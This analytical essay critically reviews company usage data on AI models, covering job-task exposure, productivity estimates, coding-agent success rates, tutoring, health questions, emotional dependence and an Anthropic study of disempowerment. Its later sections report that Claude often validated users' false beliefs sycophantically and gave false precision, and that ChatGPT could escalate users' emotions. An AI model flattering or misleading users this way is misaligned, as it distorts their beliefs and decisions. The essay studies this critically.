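### What could be done and what is done

The 2023 scores were a good guide to which tasks people would bring to an assistant. In a March 2026 study, Anthropic found that 97% of the Claude use it had matched to job tasks fell on tasks rated as directly exposed or exposed with tools. Only about half of all tasks have those ratings, so this is far better than chance, though people were never likely to use a chatbot for physical tasks such as pruning trees.

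The scores were far too high as a guide to how much people would use assistants, though they were never meant for that purpose. The same study introduced a measure called observed exposure. A task counts as covered if a model could in theory speed it up and Claude's work-related traffic contains enough of it. Fully automated use gets full weight and collaborative use gets half. Anthropic then averages across the tasks in an occupation, weighting each by the time it takes.

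In a hypothetical job, one task takes up 60% of the day, and customers have fully automated it. A second takes up 20%, and people do it together with Claude, so it counts half. A third takes up the remaining 20% and never appears in the traffic. The job's observed exposure is 60 + 10 + 0 = 70%.

According to the 2023 scores, a language model could handle 94% of the work in computing and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure was 33%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, had no observed exposure. Law, habit and missing software explain part of the gap between the scores and observed exposure. For example, the 2023 raters judged that a model could authorise drug refills and send prescriptions to pharmacies, which seems right, but Anthropic had never seen Claude do it.

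The measured exposure of data entry keyers, who copy information from documents into computer systems, depends heavily on the method. They belong to the office and administrative group, where 90% of the work is within reach according to the 2023 scores. Anthropic found only two of their nine O*NET tasks, or 22%, in Claude.ai conversations. But keyers spend most of their time on one of those two, reading source documents and entering the data. The March study weights tasks by time and includes API traffic, so it gives them an observed exposure of 67%, among the highest of any occupation.

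A task counts as covered once its Claude traffic passes a threshold, so a modest number of customers could get it counted for every data entry keyer in the country. Coverage of two-thirds therefore doesn't mean that Claude does two-thirds of America's data entry. The figure could also understate AI use, because Anthropic can't see keyers whose employers use another company's model. Conversations are matched to jobs only loosely. When a conversation matches the task of lecturing, Anthropic is unsure what that means for a teacher's lecture time, and the person typing may not be a teacher.

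Claude's users are also a poor sample of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026) note in *Who Uses AI?* that computing and mathematical jobs account for 32% of consumer Claude conversations but 3.4% of US employment, while food preparation accounts for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of employment. This mismatch affects conclusions drawn from the data. Anthropic had found that official forecasts of job growth are slightly lower for occupations with more observed exposure, and took this as some support for its measure. When Yin and Ogut reweighted the data to match the workforce, that relationship weakened by 45%. They also used logs to estimate how exposure had affected employment since ChatGPT's release. Reweighting shrank the estimate by 93% with Claude data and by 42% with data from Microsoft Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce. A larger sample of Claude conversations wouldn't fix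 this, because it would come from the same kinds of people.

### Evidence that work goes faster

The productivity prediction is about time and quality, but usage logs don't record how long a task would have taken without the assistant, so Anthropic asked Claude to estimate it. Claude estimated that tasks in the November 2025 sample would take a person an average of 3.1 hours alone and about 15 minutes with Claude. It judged 67% of Claude.ai conversations successful. Scaled up to the whole economy, such savings would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the next decade, or about 1.0 after allowing for failed tasks.

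I would not rely much on either number. The same model does the work, estimates the time saved and grades the result. Anthropic has found that Claude's estimates correlate with real times on software tasks, but estimates can correlate with real times and still all be too high. Users also choose which tasks to give Claude, and presumably avoid those they expect it to do badly. Someone who gets a three-hour report in 15 minutes has saved time only if they were going to write the report anyway.

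In a survey that Anthropic linked to the usage of about 9,700 people in spring 2026, 86% reported gains in speed and 69% reported gains in quality. The sample included only people with at least five recent sessions, so it left out those who had tried Claude and given up. About 30% worked in computing, and only 12% were women.

Records of output are harder to dismiss. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The company also produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson. Comparing employees with their own earlier output avoids the bias that would arise if the best workers adopted AI first, but it doesn't account for other changes at the company over the same period. Anthropic is also an unusually favourable setting for AI use,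 and it has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells AI tools.

In other cases, the gains may depend on changes that don't show up in conversation data. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, where people said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around it. Heavy use of an assistant for a task also doesn't mean that the task is what most limits people's work. In a study of 207,049 Claude research sessions, described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis accounted for 33.7% of sessions, against an estimated 27.6% of researchers' working time, but the scientists surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

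So assistants probably speed up many tasks for people who use them regularly, but none of these sources gives a trustworthy figure for how much.

### Can non-programmers direct a coding agent?

A more ambitious version of the productivity prediction is that assistants let people do work they could not do before. Programming is a good place to look for this effect, because there is usually some evidence of whether a program works. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

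A model inferred each user's occupation from clues such as file names and vocabulary, and was told not to treat coding alone as a sign that someone was a programmer. It inferred an occupation in about 70% of sessions. Another classifier judged whether users had done what they set out to do. A success counted as "verified" only if there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes to the code or the user's explicit confirmation.

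In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. For at least partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. The ten largest occupational groups all came within seven points of the software group, and managers scored slightly higher. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at directing an agent, or may be more likely to say so when they get what they asked for.

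Users' knowledge of the problem mattered more than their occupation. Claude rated each user's expertise in the specific task, so an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. When a session had problems, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for other users. The comparisons are between sessions of the same kind, month and estimated value.

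The near-tie between occupations doesn't show that a lawyer with Claude Code can replace an engineer, because people choose their own projects, and a script that flags missing clauses in a folder of contracts is probably easier than a change to a bank's payment system. The expertise result has a circularity problem, because the ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly may have made its user look like a novice. Nobody checked whether the code was still in use a month later.

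Experience with the tool seems to help too. According to PPC Land's report on the March edition of the Economic Index, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even after controlling for the task, model and country. They may have learned to use it better, or the people for whom it never worked may have left by then.

Despite these doubts, the study is good evidence that people who don't work in software can get working code from an agent if they understand the problem they want solved.

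### Tutoring and cheating

People use assistants to learn. Tutoring or teaching made up 10.2% of ChatGPT messages in the study by Chatterji and colleagues. The study excluded anyone who gave an age under 18, so most schoolchildren are missing. Anthropic found that the share of Claude.ai conversations matching education tasks rose from 9% in January 2025 to 15% in November, although some of these came from teachers preparing materials. Coursework makes up a larger share of conversations in poorer countries, and the largest share in Indonesia. Anthropic notes that Microsoft also found use for school associated with lower incomes and use for leisure with higher ones.

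Cheating is much harder to measure because the ChatGPT study had no label for it. The study would probably count a student's request to "write 500 words on Hamlet" as writing, along with requests from office workers and novelists, so the 10.2% figure leaves out much of the behaviour that worries teachers.

The June edition of Anthropic's index comes closer, because it shows what coursework conversations produce. Documents and reports made up 21% and academic papers 6%, while explanations made up 20% and educational materials 11%. These figures don't establish how much of the use was cheating and how much was tutoring, although the first two categories could suggest cheating and the last two, with a nearly equal total, tutoring. A student may hand in a generated essay or compare it with their own, and a teacher may have forbidden students to get a question explained. As Balayn and colleagues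 pointed out, the length of an exchange doesn't distinguish the two either.

In Anthropic's survey, 68% of respondents said they learned more with AI, and those who handed over whole tasks were as likely to say so as those who worked through them with Claude. This is weak evidence against the fear that delegation stops people learning, because people are poor judges of their own learning, and Anthropic accepts that skills could erode while users feel they are improving. Trials that compare students with and without an AI tutor are a much better test of whether students learn.

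The logs therefore confirm heavy demand for tutoring. They leave the amount of cheating unknown, and the amount of learning too.

### Health questions

People do ask assistants medical questions, as the prediction about health assumed. How many do so is less clear, because the usage categories don't separate medical questions from other topics. Chatterji and colleagues used a category called "Health, Fitness, Beauty, or Self-Care", which covers both chest pain and skincare. This category is part of practical guidance, where tutoring and how-to advice account for nearly two-thirds of messages. The rest of practical guidance, a little under 10% of all ChatGPT messages, is split between the health category and creative brainstorming.

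Health questions could exceed that remainder, because some would probably be counted in another category. Advice fitted to a person's circumstances counts as practical guidance, but a factual question, such as the usual dose of a drug, would probably be classified as seeking information. Even a small share represents many messages, since each percentage point of ChatGPT traffic in June 2025 was about 26 million messages a day.

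Anthropic reports that Claude conversations shift at weekends from business correspondence and slide decks towards medical questions, investment advice and emotional support. Personal conversations rise from around 35% of the total on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. A drop in work traffic of a little under half would be enough to produce that rise, and would increase every personal topic's share, even if the number of personal conversations stayed the same. The shift therefore doesn't show that people ask Claude more medical questions at weekends, for example because the doctor's surgery is closed.

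Matching conversations to occupations can also make personal use look like work. On Claude.ai, Anthropic found a long tail of conversations matched to healthcare practitioners' tasks in which people wanted information or advice on personal matters. Most of these people were not doctors at work, but a reader who saw only the occupational label could easily count their questions as evidence of clinicians' productivity.

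Legal questions are even harder to count because none of the ChatGPT study's 24 labels is specific to law. A tenant's question about a deposit would have to go under how-to advice or specific information.

None of these figures measures whether the answers were right. To test the original worry about wrong drug doses and bad legal advice, someone would have to check the answers against medical or legal knowledge.

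### Uses nobody had listed

Some uses of assistants appear on none of the lists of predictions. Clio's clusters included people who asked Claude to interpret their dreams, modelled traffic flow, or had Claude act as Dungeon Master, the player who narrates and referees a fantasy role-playing game. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about elderly care.

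In the daily samples in the June edition, recipe requests are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and requests for sleep advice peak at about 5 a.m. Most of the creative writing that people do for themselves is fan fiction, poetry or the invention of imaginary worlds.

Most of these uses are probably small. On ChatGPT, games and role-play together made up 0.4% of messages. But the lists also gave little attention to life outside work in general, which by June 2025 accounted for nearly three-quarters of ChatGPT's consumer traffic. The lists were mostly meant to identify dangers, and the main benefits they named were work, study and advice. Few people in 2021 would have thought it worth predicting that hundreds of millions of users would want help with everyday tasks such as cooking.

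Some of the unlisted uses may still be relevant to the predictions. For example, dream interpretation could be harmless fun or could make someone surer of an unfounded belief, and readers can't tell which from the cluster's name.

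## Company data on emotional support and dependence

Estimates of how often people talk to an AI assistant about their personal lives range from 1.9% of ChatGPT messages to about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, with two figures for Claude in between. The companies did not design these estimates to be compared, and much of the gap seems to come from differences in what each company counted.

### How common personal use is

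Chatterji and colleagues report the lowest figure, with their classifier labeling 1.9% of ChatGPT messages "Relationships and Personal Reflection". They contrast this with a 2025 ranking by Zao-Sanders in which therapy and companionship were the most common use of generative AI. Zao-Sanders collected examples by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles, and people are probably more likely to post about emotional support from a chatbot than about routine help such as shortening a memo.

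The ChatGPT label is narrow, because the classifier gave each message only one label. *openai-classifier-prompts* (cipherself, 2025) reproduces the prompt, which puts a message from a user whose wife is mad at him under relationships. But a request for tips on reducing stress counts as health, an apology email to a boss counts as personal writing, and "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" counts as games and role-play. If someone discussed a breakup for twenty messages and then asked for help wording a text to their ex, the request would probably count as writing.

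Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers "affective" conversations, which are personal exchanges people have with Claude because of an emotional or psychological need. These include interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, and romantic or sexual role-play. Of about 4.5 million conversations from 13 days in April 2025, Anthropic counted 131,484 (2.9%) as affective, after excluding those mainly meant to produce content, such as blog posts or stories, and role-play with fewer than four user messages. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Romantic or sexual role-play made up less than 0.1%, which Anthropic says reflects Claude's training to discourage it.

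A year later, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counted conversations in which people ask what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job, and excluded general requests for information. Anthropic drew a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and classified 37,657 of them, about 6%, as seeking guidance. Health and wellness (27%) and careers (26%) were each more than twice as common as relationships (12%).

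The highest and least documented figure comes from an internal OpenAI document, which The New York Times reported on 29 November 2026. According to the document, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those are about relationships and other interpersonal problems. Faisal (2026) reports in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* that an OpenAI employee shared the document with the newspaper and that the company hasn't published the figure. Without the document, outsiders can't check how OpenAI defined life advice or drew its sample. Faisal also gives Anthropic's 6% as a share of users in a dataset from December 2025, although Anthropic reported it as a share of conversations from the following spring.

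| Assistant and share | Unit | Period | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 1.9% | Messages, one from each sampled conversation | May 2024 to June 2025 | Personal reflection, or advice on relationships and feelings |
| Claude, 2.9% | Conversations | 6 to 18 April 2025 | Personal exchanges with an emotional or psychological motive |
| Claude, about 6% | Conversations, filtered for unique users | March and April 2026 | Questions about what the user should do in their own life |
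| ChatGPT, about 15% | Conversations | Unpublished; reported in November 2026 | "Life advice" |

The difference between counting messages and counting conversations probably matters less than it seems to, because the ChatGPT study's sampling gave long conversations no extra weight. It still matters when people change the subject, because a conversation mainly about a marriage can contain many messages about other things.

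The studies define their categories differently. Career and health questions make up over half of what Anthropic calls guidance, most of which the ChatGPT study would have labeled as something else. The figures still don't match when the comparison covers only relationships: 1.9% for ChatGPT in the 2025 study (including messages about feelings), about 0.7% for Claude in 2026 (12% of 6%), and about 7% for ChatGPT in the internal document. The two services attract different people, which could explain some of the gap between them, but not the nearly fourfold gap between the two ChatGPT figures.

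Growth in personal use could explain part of the gap. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the share of work-related messages on ChatGPT kept falling until December 2025. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages in which users express something without asking for information or action rose from just under 8% to 13.8% in the year to June 2025. But Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) reports that practical advice made up 28.1% of requests, almost the same as the 29% of mid-2025. That category probably includes much of the life advice. If life advice had grown several times over, the category should have grown too, unless people had asked for much less of other kinds of advice. A broader definition therefore more likely explains most of the gap.

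### What people look for, and whether it helps

Most affective conversations in Anthropic's 2025 study involved interpersonal advice or coaching on matters such as a career change or a romantic relationship. People turned to Claude for companionship when they faced persistent loneliness, existential dread or difficulty forming connections. Longer coaching or counselling conversations occasionally became companionship, although the person had not originally sought it.

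Some of the counselling conversations came from people, apparently mental health professionals, who wanted help with clinical documents and assessment materials. The classifier's instructions excluded such tasks, so at least some of these conversations were probably mislabelled. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that human raters labelled 100 conversations that users had agreed to share, and agreed with Claude on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time. That overall rate is respectable for such a fuzzy judgement, but it doesn't show how many of the 131,484 conversations were false positives.

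Anthropic tested whether conversations made people's mood worse by comparing the tone of the first three and last three user messages in conversations with at least six user messages. The tone became slightly more positive on average, and large swings were uncommon. Anthropic calls the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring.

I don't find this result very reassuring. Anthropic acknowledges that people usually describe the problem first, so their later messages may sound calmer whether or not they feel better. Anthropic also instructed the classifier to ignore a message's subject, and gave "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of positive sentiment. A suicidal user who became calmer about dying could therefore count as an improvement.

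ChatGPT users seem pleased with this kind of conversation. Chatterji and colleagues had a model judge from each user's next message whether the user was satisfied. Self-expression, the topic that includes relationships, small talk and role-play, had more than seven satisfied reactions for every dissatisfied one, the best ratio of any topic. But a reply that takes the user's side in a quarrel will usually please the user, even if it makes the quarrel worse. Faisal reports that OpenAI's model behaviour team reviewed ChatGPT's relationship advice and warned that ChatGPT could escalate users' emotions, start analysing before it had enough context, and give definite answers to questions nobody can answer, such as whether a man will love the user again.

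The benefit also depends on what people would have done otherwise. In Anthropic's guidance study, 22% of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, such as from friends, family or professionals. Others told Claude they were using AI because they couldn't find or afford a professional. For them, even mediocre advice might be an improvement, but the transcripts don't show what happened next.

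These studies confirm that people seek emotional support from assistants. They provide little evidence about dependence, because Anthropic analysed conversations and did not follow users over time. Anthropic found that users contributed an average of no more than 1.15 conversations each to any affective category, and concluded that heavy users were not driving its results. However, this evidence is weaker if Anthropic sampled only a small fraction of all conversations. If it sampled one conversation in fifty, someone with fifty affective conversations would appear in the sample about once, and would look the same as someone who had only one.

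### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed individual users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them, and surveyed users. The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT aloud in real time, because the researchers expected speech to encourage more emotional use than typing.

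Their 25 classifiers work in two tiers. Five broad classifiers each check the whole conversation for one theme: loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem problems, compulsive or unhealthy use, or possible dependence on the model. The other 20 detect specific signs. Twelve cover the user's messages, such as expressions of affection or requests for support. Six cover the assistant's messages, such as calling the user "honey", and two cover a message together with its reply.

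The researchers linked each specific classifier to one or more of the broad ones. A specific classifier runs only if at least one of its broad classifiers flags the conversation, and otherwise the system records a negative result. This saves a lot of computing, because most conversations have little emotional content, but the specific classifiers can't catch what the broad ones miss. If a user calls ChatGPT "my love" while asking for a recipe, and none of the relevant broad classifiers flags the conversation, the affection classifier never runs.

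The method can also produce false positives. The researchers acknowledge that these are more likely in long conversations, because one sign anywhere in a conversation is enough for it to count. They say the results describe ChatGPT use statistically but may be wrong about any particular conversation.

Phang and colleagues compared "power users" of Advanced Voice Mode with a control group, a random sample of people who used the same mode. The comparison therefore leaves out people who only type. Anyone who ranked among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day counted as a power user from then until the end of the study. Power users had higher rates on all the classifiers, and more than twice the rate for some signs, such as pet names.

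The researchers then looked more closely at about 6,000 power users who held over 80% of their conversations in English. Even in this group, most users showed most of the signs in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. The signs appeared regularly only among the top tenth of users, and in a few cases in more than half of a user's conversations.

A few people can account for most emotional use even when it appears in only a small share of conversations. Suppose 100 people each hold 100 conversations. Ninety of them show a sign of emotional use in one conversation each, and the other ten show it in 30 each. Those ten people account for 300 of the 390 conversations with the sign, or 77%, although the sign appears in under 4% of all conversations. Someone who saw only the overall share could easily conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

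The researchers ranked users separately for each sign, so the top tenth for pet names may not be the same people as the top tenth for loneliness. The 6,000 users also used ChatGPT unusually heavily. Emotional use is probably at least as concentrated among all ChatGPT users, since most of them use ChatGPT much less than this group, but the study didn't measure that directly.

For the survey, OpenAI showed a pop-up with 11 multiple-choice questions to members of both groups in November 2024. It received 4,076 replies, 2,333 from control users and 1,743 from power users. The groups gave similar answers, though power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality. Only a minority of either group considered it a friend or preferred it to face-to-face conversation. The survey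 could have missed many of the most attached users, because answering was optional and the pop-up appeared only on the website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

For about 400 people, the researchers had both survey answers and enough English conversations to analyse. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend also tended to have more conversations with signs of affection, support seeking and possible dependence. Wallach and colleagues recommend this kind of indirect check, and the correlation makes the classifiers more credible. It doesn't show that these people neglected friends or obligations, which is part of what emotional reliance means.

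### Attachment and distress among a week's users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of emotional attachment or serious distress in a given week. It published only percentages, so the last column below converts them to numbers of users, based on ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users in July 2025.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
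|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 1 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) | About 1 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | About 500,000 |

The rows can't be added because some people show more than one of these signs. In the row on suicide, the share of messages uses a broader definition than the share of users, so the two aren't directly comparable.

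The two percentages for attachment allow a rough estimate of how many such messages each person writes. People sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, and 0.03% of that is 5.4 million, or about five a week for each of the million people. The average user sent about 26 messages of all kinds. The average of five could easily combine many people who wrote one affectionate message with a few who wrote dozens, which would fit the pattern Phang and colleagues found among heavy voice users.

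OpenAI calls the estimates initial and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. It accepts some false positives to catch more real cases, but doesn't report sensitivity or specificity. If it had counted users with a classifier as specific as the one in the earlier worked example, about 0.1% of users would have been false positives, which is two-thirds of the reported rate for attachment. The true figure could therefore be far below a million people, or it could be higher if the classifier misses many cases.

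Even specialists find these judgements difficult. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. They were rating the replies, not the users' condition, but inferring mania from a few typed messages is unlikely to be easier for a classifier.

### Comparison with background rates

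Any group of 700 million people will include many who are suicidal or psychotic, whether or not they use an assistant. To judge whether OpenAI's figures are high, researchers need to know how common these problems are among similar people over the same period. The comparison group would have to be fairly young, because adults under 26 sent nearly half of the messages from ChatGPT users who gave their age.

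The expected weekly rate depends heavily on how long the signs last. Suppose that 1% of a population makes a suicide plan in a year. If each person shows signs of it in only one week, about 0.02% of the population will show signs in any given week. If the signs last for eight weeks, the weekly rate will be about 0.15%. OpenAI's figure would be about eight times the first rate but would match the second.

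Even a match with the background rate would be hard to interpret, because many people with suicidal plans presumably never mention them to an assistant. If the rate on ChatGPT equalled the population rate, either nearly everyone with such plans confides in ChatGPT, or its users are more troubled than average, or many of the flags are wrong. A higher rate wouldn't show that ChatGPT causes distress either, because people in distress may turn to it for help.

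Emotional attachment to chatbots has no background rate from before chatbots existed. It would be more useful to compare attached users with otherwise similar people who don't use an assistant, to see whether the attached users go on to spend less time with friends or have more trouble at work. Conversation records can't provide this comparison because they cover only people who use assistants.

### Cause and trend

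The data are good evidence that some people depend emotionally on ChatGPT and that signs of dependence are concentrated in a small group. They are much weaker evidence about how these people became dependent or whether the group is growing.

It is hard to tell from usage data whether a human-sounding voice makes people engage more emotionally. In an initial set of 398,707 conversations, most of the classifiers found signs of emotional engagement three to ten times as often in voice as in text. But the team's randomised trial, which assigned people to voice or text, found no clear evidence that voice users showed more of these signs. Phang and colleagues think that people who want emotional engagement choose voice. Heavy use in general may have a similar explanation, since lonely people have more reason to talk to an assistant for hours.

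The researchers also followed power users for up to three months and fitted a line to each person's daily rate of emotional signs. The rate stayed flat or fell for most people and rose for a small minority. This counts against the idea that heavy use normally leads to deepening attachment. However, people entered the power-user group on a day of exceptionally heavy use, so some decline afterwards is to be expected. Three months may also be too short to see dependence develop. Where the rate rose, the researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was the model's behaviour or something in the person's life, such as a bereavement.

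Identifying a trend across all ChatGPT users would require at least two comparable estimates. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), reports safer replies in difficult test conversations but gives no new figures for how many users show signs of distress or attachment. In October 2025, OpenAI also warned that its future measurements might not be directly comparable with earlier ones. According to OpenAI, that month's update cut unsuitable replies in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80%. ChatGPT now also encourages users in these conversations to spend time with other people. These changes might reduce attachment, but nobody has published data that would show whether they did.

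The data also have a gap for teenagers, because the ChatGPT usage study left most of them out and Claude.ai is for adults only. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026 (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*).

The number of people affected could also grow while the rate falls. IT之家's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's data, reports that ChatGPT had over a billion users by August 2026 but doesn't specify whether that is a weekly count. If it is weekly, the share of users with heightened attachment would have had to fall by 30%, from 0.15% to about 0.105%, to keep the number of people at about a million.

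## Company data on distorted beliefs and delegated decisions

Two other predictions are that users would come away from assistants with false beliefs and that they would hand over decisions they ought to make themselves. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Who's in Charge?*, using about 1.5 million consumer Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which also published a shorter account, *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026).

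### From lost autonomy to three kinds of distortion

Because "loss of autonomy" is too vague to measure, Sharma and colleagues narrowed it to "situational disempowerment", in which a person holds false beliefs about their situation, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values.

The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could wrongly convince this person that the land is degraded scrub, which distorts a belief. It could talk them into putting economic needs first when they care more about wildlife, which distorts a value judgement. Or it could draft a public comment that doesn't reflect their view, and they could send it because they are short of time, which distorts only their action.

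The definition of disempowerment leaves out much of the predicted loss of skills. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on their values, so someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after buying a GPS device is not disempowered. Deferring to others doesn't count in itself, since people often have good reason to do it.

A transcript rarely shows a user's real values or what the user did next, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, which is whether a conversation is of a kind that could lead to distortion. They compare such a conversation to a visit to a doctor, who controls access to drugs and shapes the patient's understanding of the illness. The doctor could easily disempower the patient, but whether this happens depends on how the doctor behaves.

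They graded each kind of potential from none to severe:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude leaves a minor error uncorrected | Claude validates a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information |
| Value judgements | The user occasionally asks what Claude thinks is right | The user does so regularly, and Claude acts as the judge | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude |
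| Actions | The user wants input on minor decisions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

They also graded four "amplifying factors" that might make distortion more likely: vulnerability (such as an acute crisis), attachment to Claude, reliance on it for daily life, and a habit of treating it as a superior authority.

### How Claude graded Claude's conversations

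The analysis had four steps:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, discarded conversations that were plainly technical or factual. It kept 110,233 of the 1,499,397 conversations, or 7.35%.
2. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, graded the remaining conversations on all seven scales.
3. Where the potential was moderate or severe, Opus looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user's regret.
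4. Opus summarised the behaviour in each conversation, and the researchers used Clio's method to group the summaries into clusters.

The first step also removed users who showed malicious intent, because the researchers think an assistant should not empower such people. Excluding them is reasonable, but it may hide some of the worst outcomes. If a user came to believe falsely that someone was persecuting them and then asked for help hurting that person, this step could remove the conversation from the data.

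To check the first step, the researchers ran both Haiku and Opus on 5,000 conversations that users had rated. Haiku would have discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus graded moderate or severe on any scale. A loss of that size would lower the published rates only slightly.

The check on the grading was much smaller. One person graded 50 English conversations on the seven scales, giving 350 grades. Opus gave the same grade 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is a lenient measure, since it counts a moderate grade from the person and a severe grade from Opus as agreement.

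Fifty conversations are also far too few to measure how often Opus gives a rare grade by mistake. Opus graded about 1,140 conversations, roughly 1% of those that passed the screen, as having severe potential for distorted beliefs. Wrongly giving that grade to just 1% of the harmless conversations could account for nearly the whole total. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* also suspected that the false positive rate might be higher than such a low reported rate.

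At least one scale also captured the opposite of what it was meant to measure. Among conversations that Opus flagged because the user treated Claude as a superior, the second most common pattern was users having Claude call them "Master" or act as their servant. Sharma and colleagues report this problem and warn against treating their rates as precise estimates.

Another objection is that Anthropic's model was judging Anthropic's product. The company has an interest in low numbers, although it did publish some unflattering findings. Shared blind spots seem a more serious problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which handled about 62% of the conversations, comes from the same company as the grader, so the grader may well have missed the same false claims that Sonnet missed. The researchers published their prompts, so other companies could repeat the analysis on their own logs with a different grader.

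### How common the risky conversations were

Anthropic gives the rates as one in so many conversations:

| Potential for distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severe rate for distorted beliefs is 0.076% of conversations. OpenAI's 0.07% figure for possible psychosis or mania is similar only by coincidence, because it is a share of weekly users and refers to the user's condition.

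Delegated actions were the most common problem at the moderate level and the least common at the severe level, probably because a severe grade by definition requires someone to hand over many decisions in several areas of life, which a single conversation rarely shows. The researchers couldn't link one person's conversations, so someone who let Claude decide about a job, a marriage and a loan in separate conversations would look like three moderate cases. For the same reason, they also couldn't estimate the share of users affected.

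A conversation may contain more than one of the three kinds of distortion, so adding their rates could count some conversations more than once. Opus graded about 7,200 conversations as moderate or severe for beliefs, 7,900 for value judgements and 13,200 for actions. Depending on how much these groups overlap, between 0.9% and 1.9% of all conversations had at least one moderate or severe distortion.

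The rate varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, although a chart in Anthropic's post shows about 9.5%. The rate was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and under 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. The overall rate is therefore low partly because people use Claude so much for programming. Programming makes up a much smaller share of ChatGPT use, so ChatGPT's overall rate would be higher if its rates within each topic were the same as Claude's, but nobody knows whether they are.

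Severe vulnerability appeared in about one conversation in 300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 300,000 such conversations, and 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. These figures assume that other services have the same rates as Claude, and scaling up the rates also scales up any grading errors.

Opus found signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations, about a tenth of those with moderate or severe potential for it. It found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations, about one in fifty of those with moderate or severe potential. It found no signs of distorted value judgements.

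These three results can't be compared directly because the tests were different. For beliefs, the user only had to express new conviction about something false. For actions and value judgements, the user also had to express regret or discomfort and connect it to Claude. If someone sent a message Claude had drafted, lost a friend over it and never came back to complain, the case wouldn't count.

The researchers therefore regard their figures as probable lower bounds. The figures could also be too high because of false positives, since they had only a handful of confirmed examples to check these classifiers against. The researchers describe serious cases in which some people ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and others sent Claude's words to a partner or relative and immediately regretted it.

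### Agreement as a route to false beliefs

Weidinger and colleagues worried that a model would state something false, such as a wrong drug dosage, and that the user would believe it. In the Claude conversations, the user more often stated the belief and Claude agreed with it. Sharma and colleagues call this sycophantic validation, where sycophancy means a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism in conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs.

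The second most common problem was false precision, such as Claude giving a percentage for something nobody could know. Outright fabrication was rare. The distorted beliefs were most often about what another person thought or felt.

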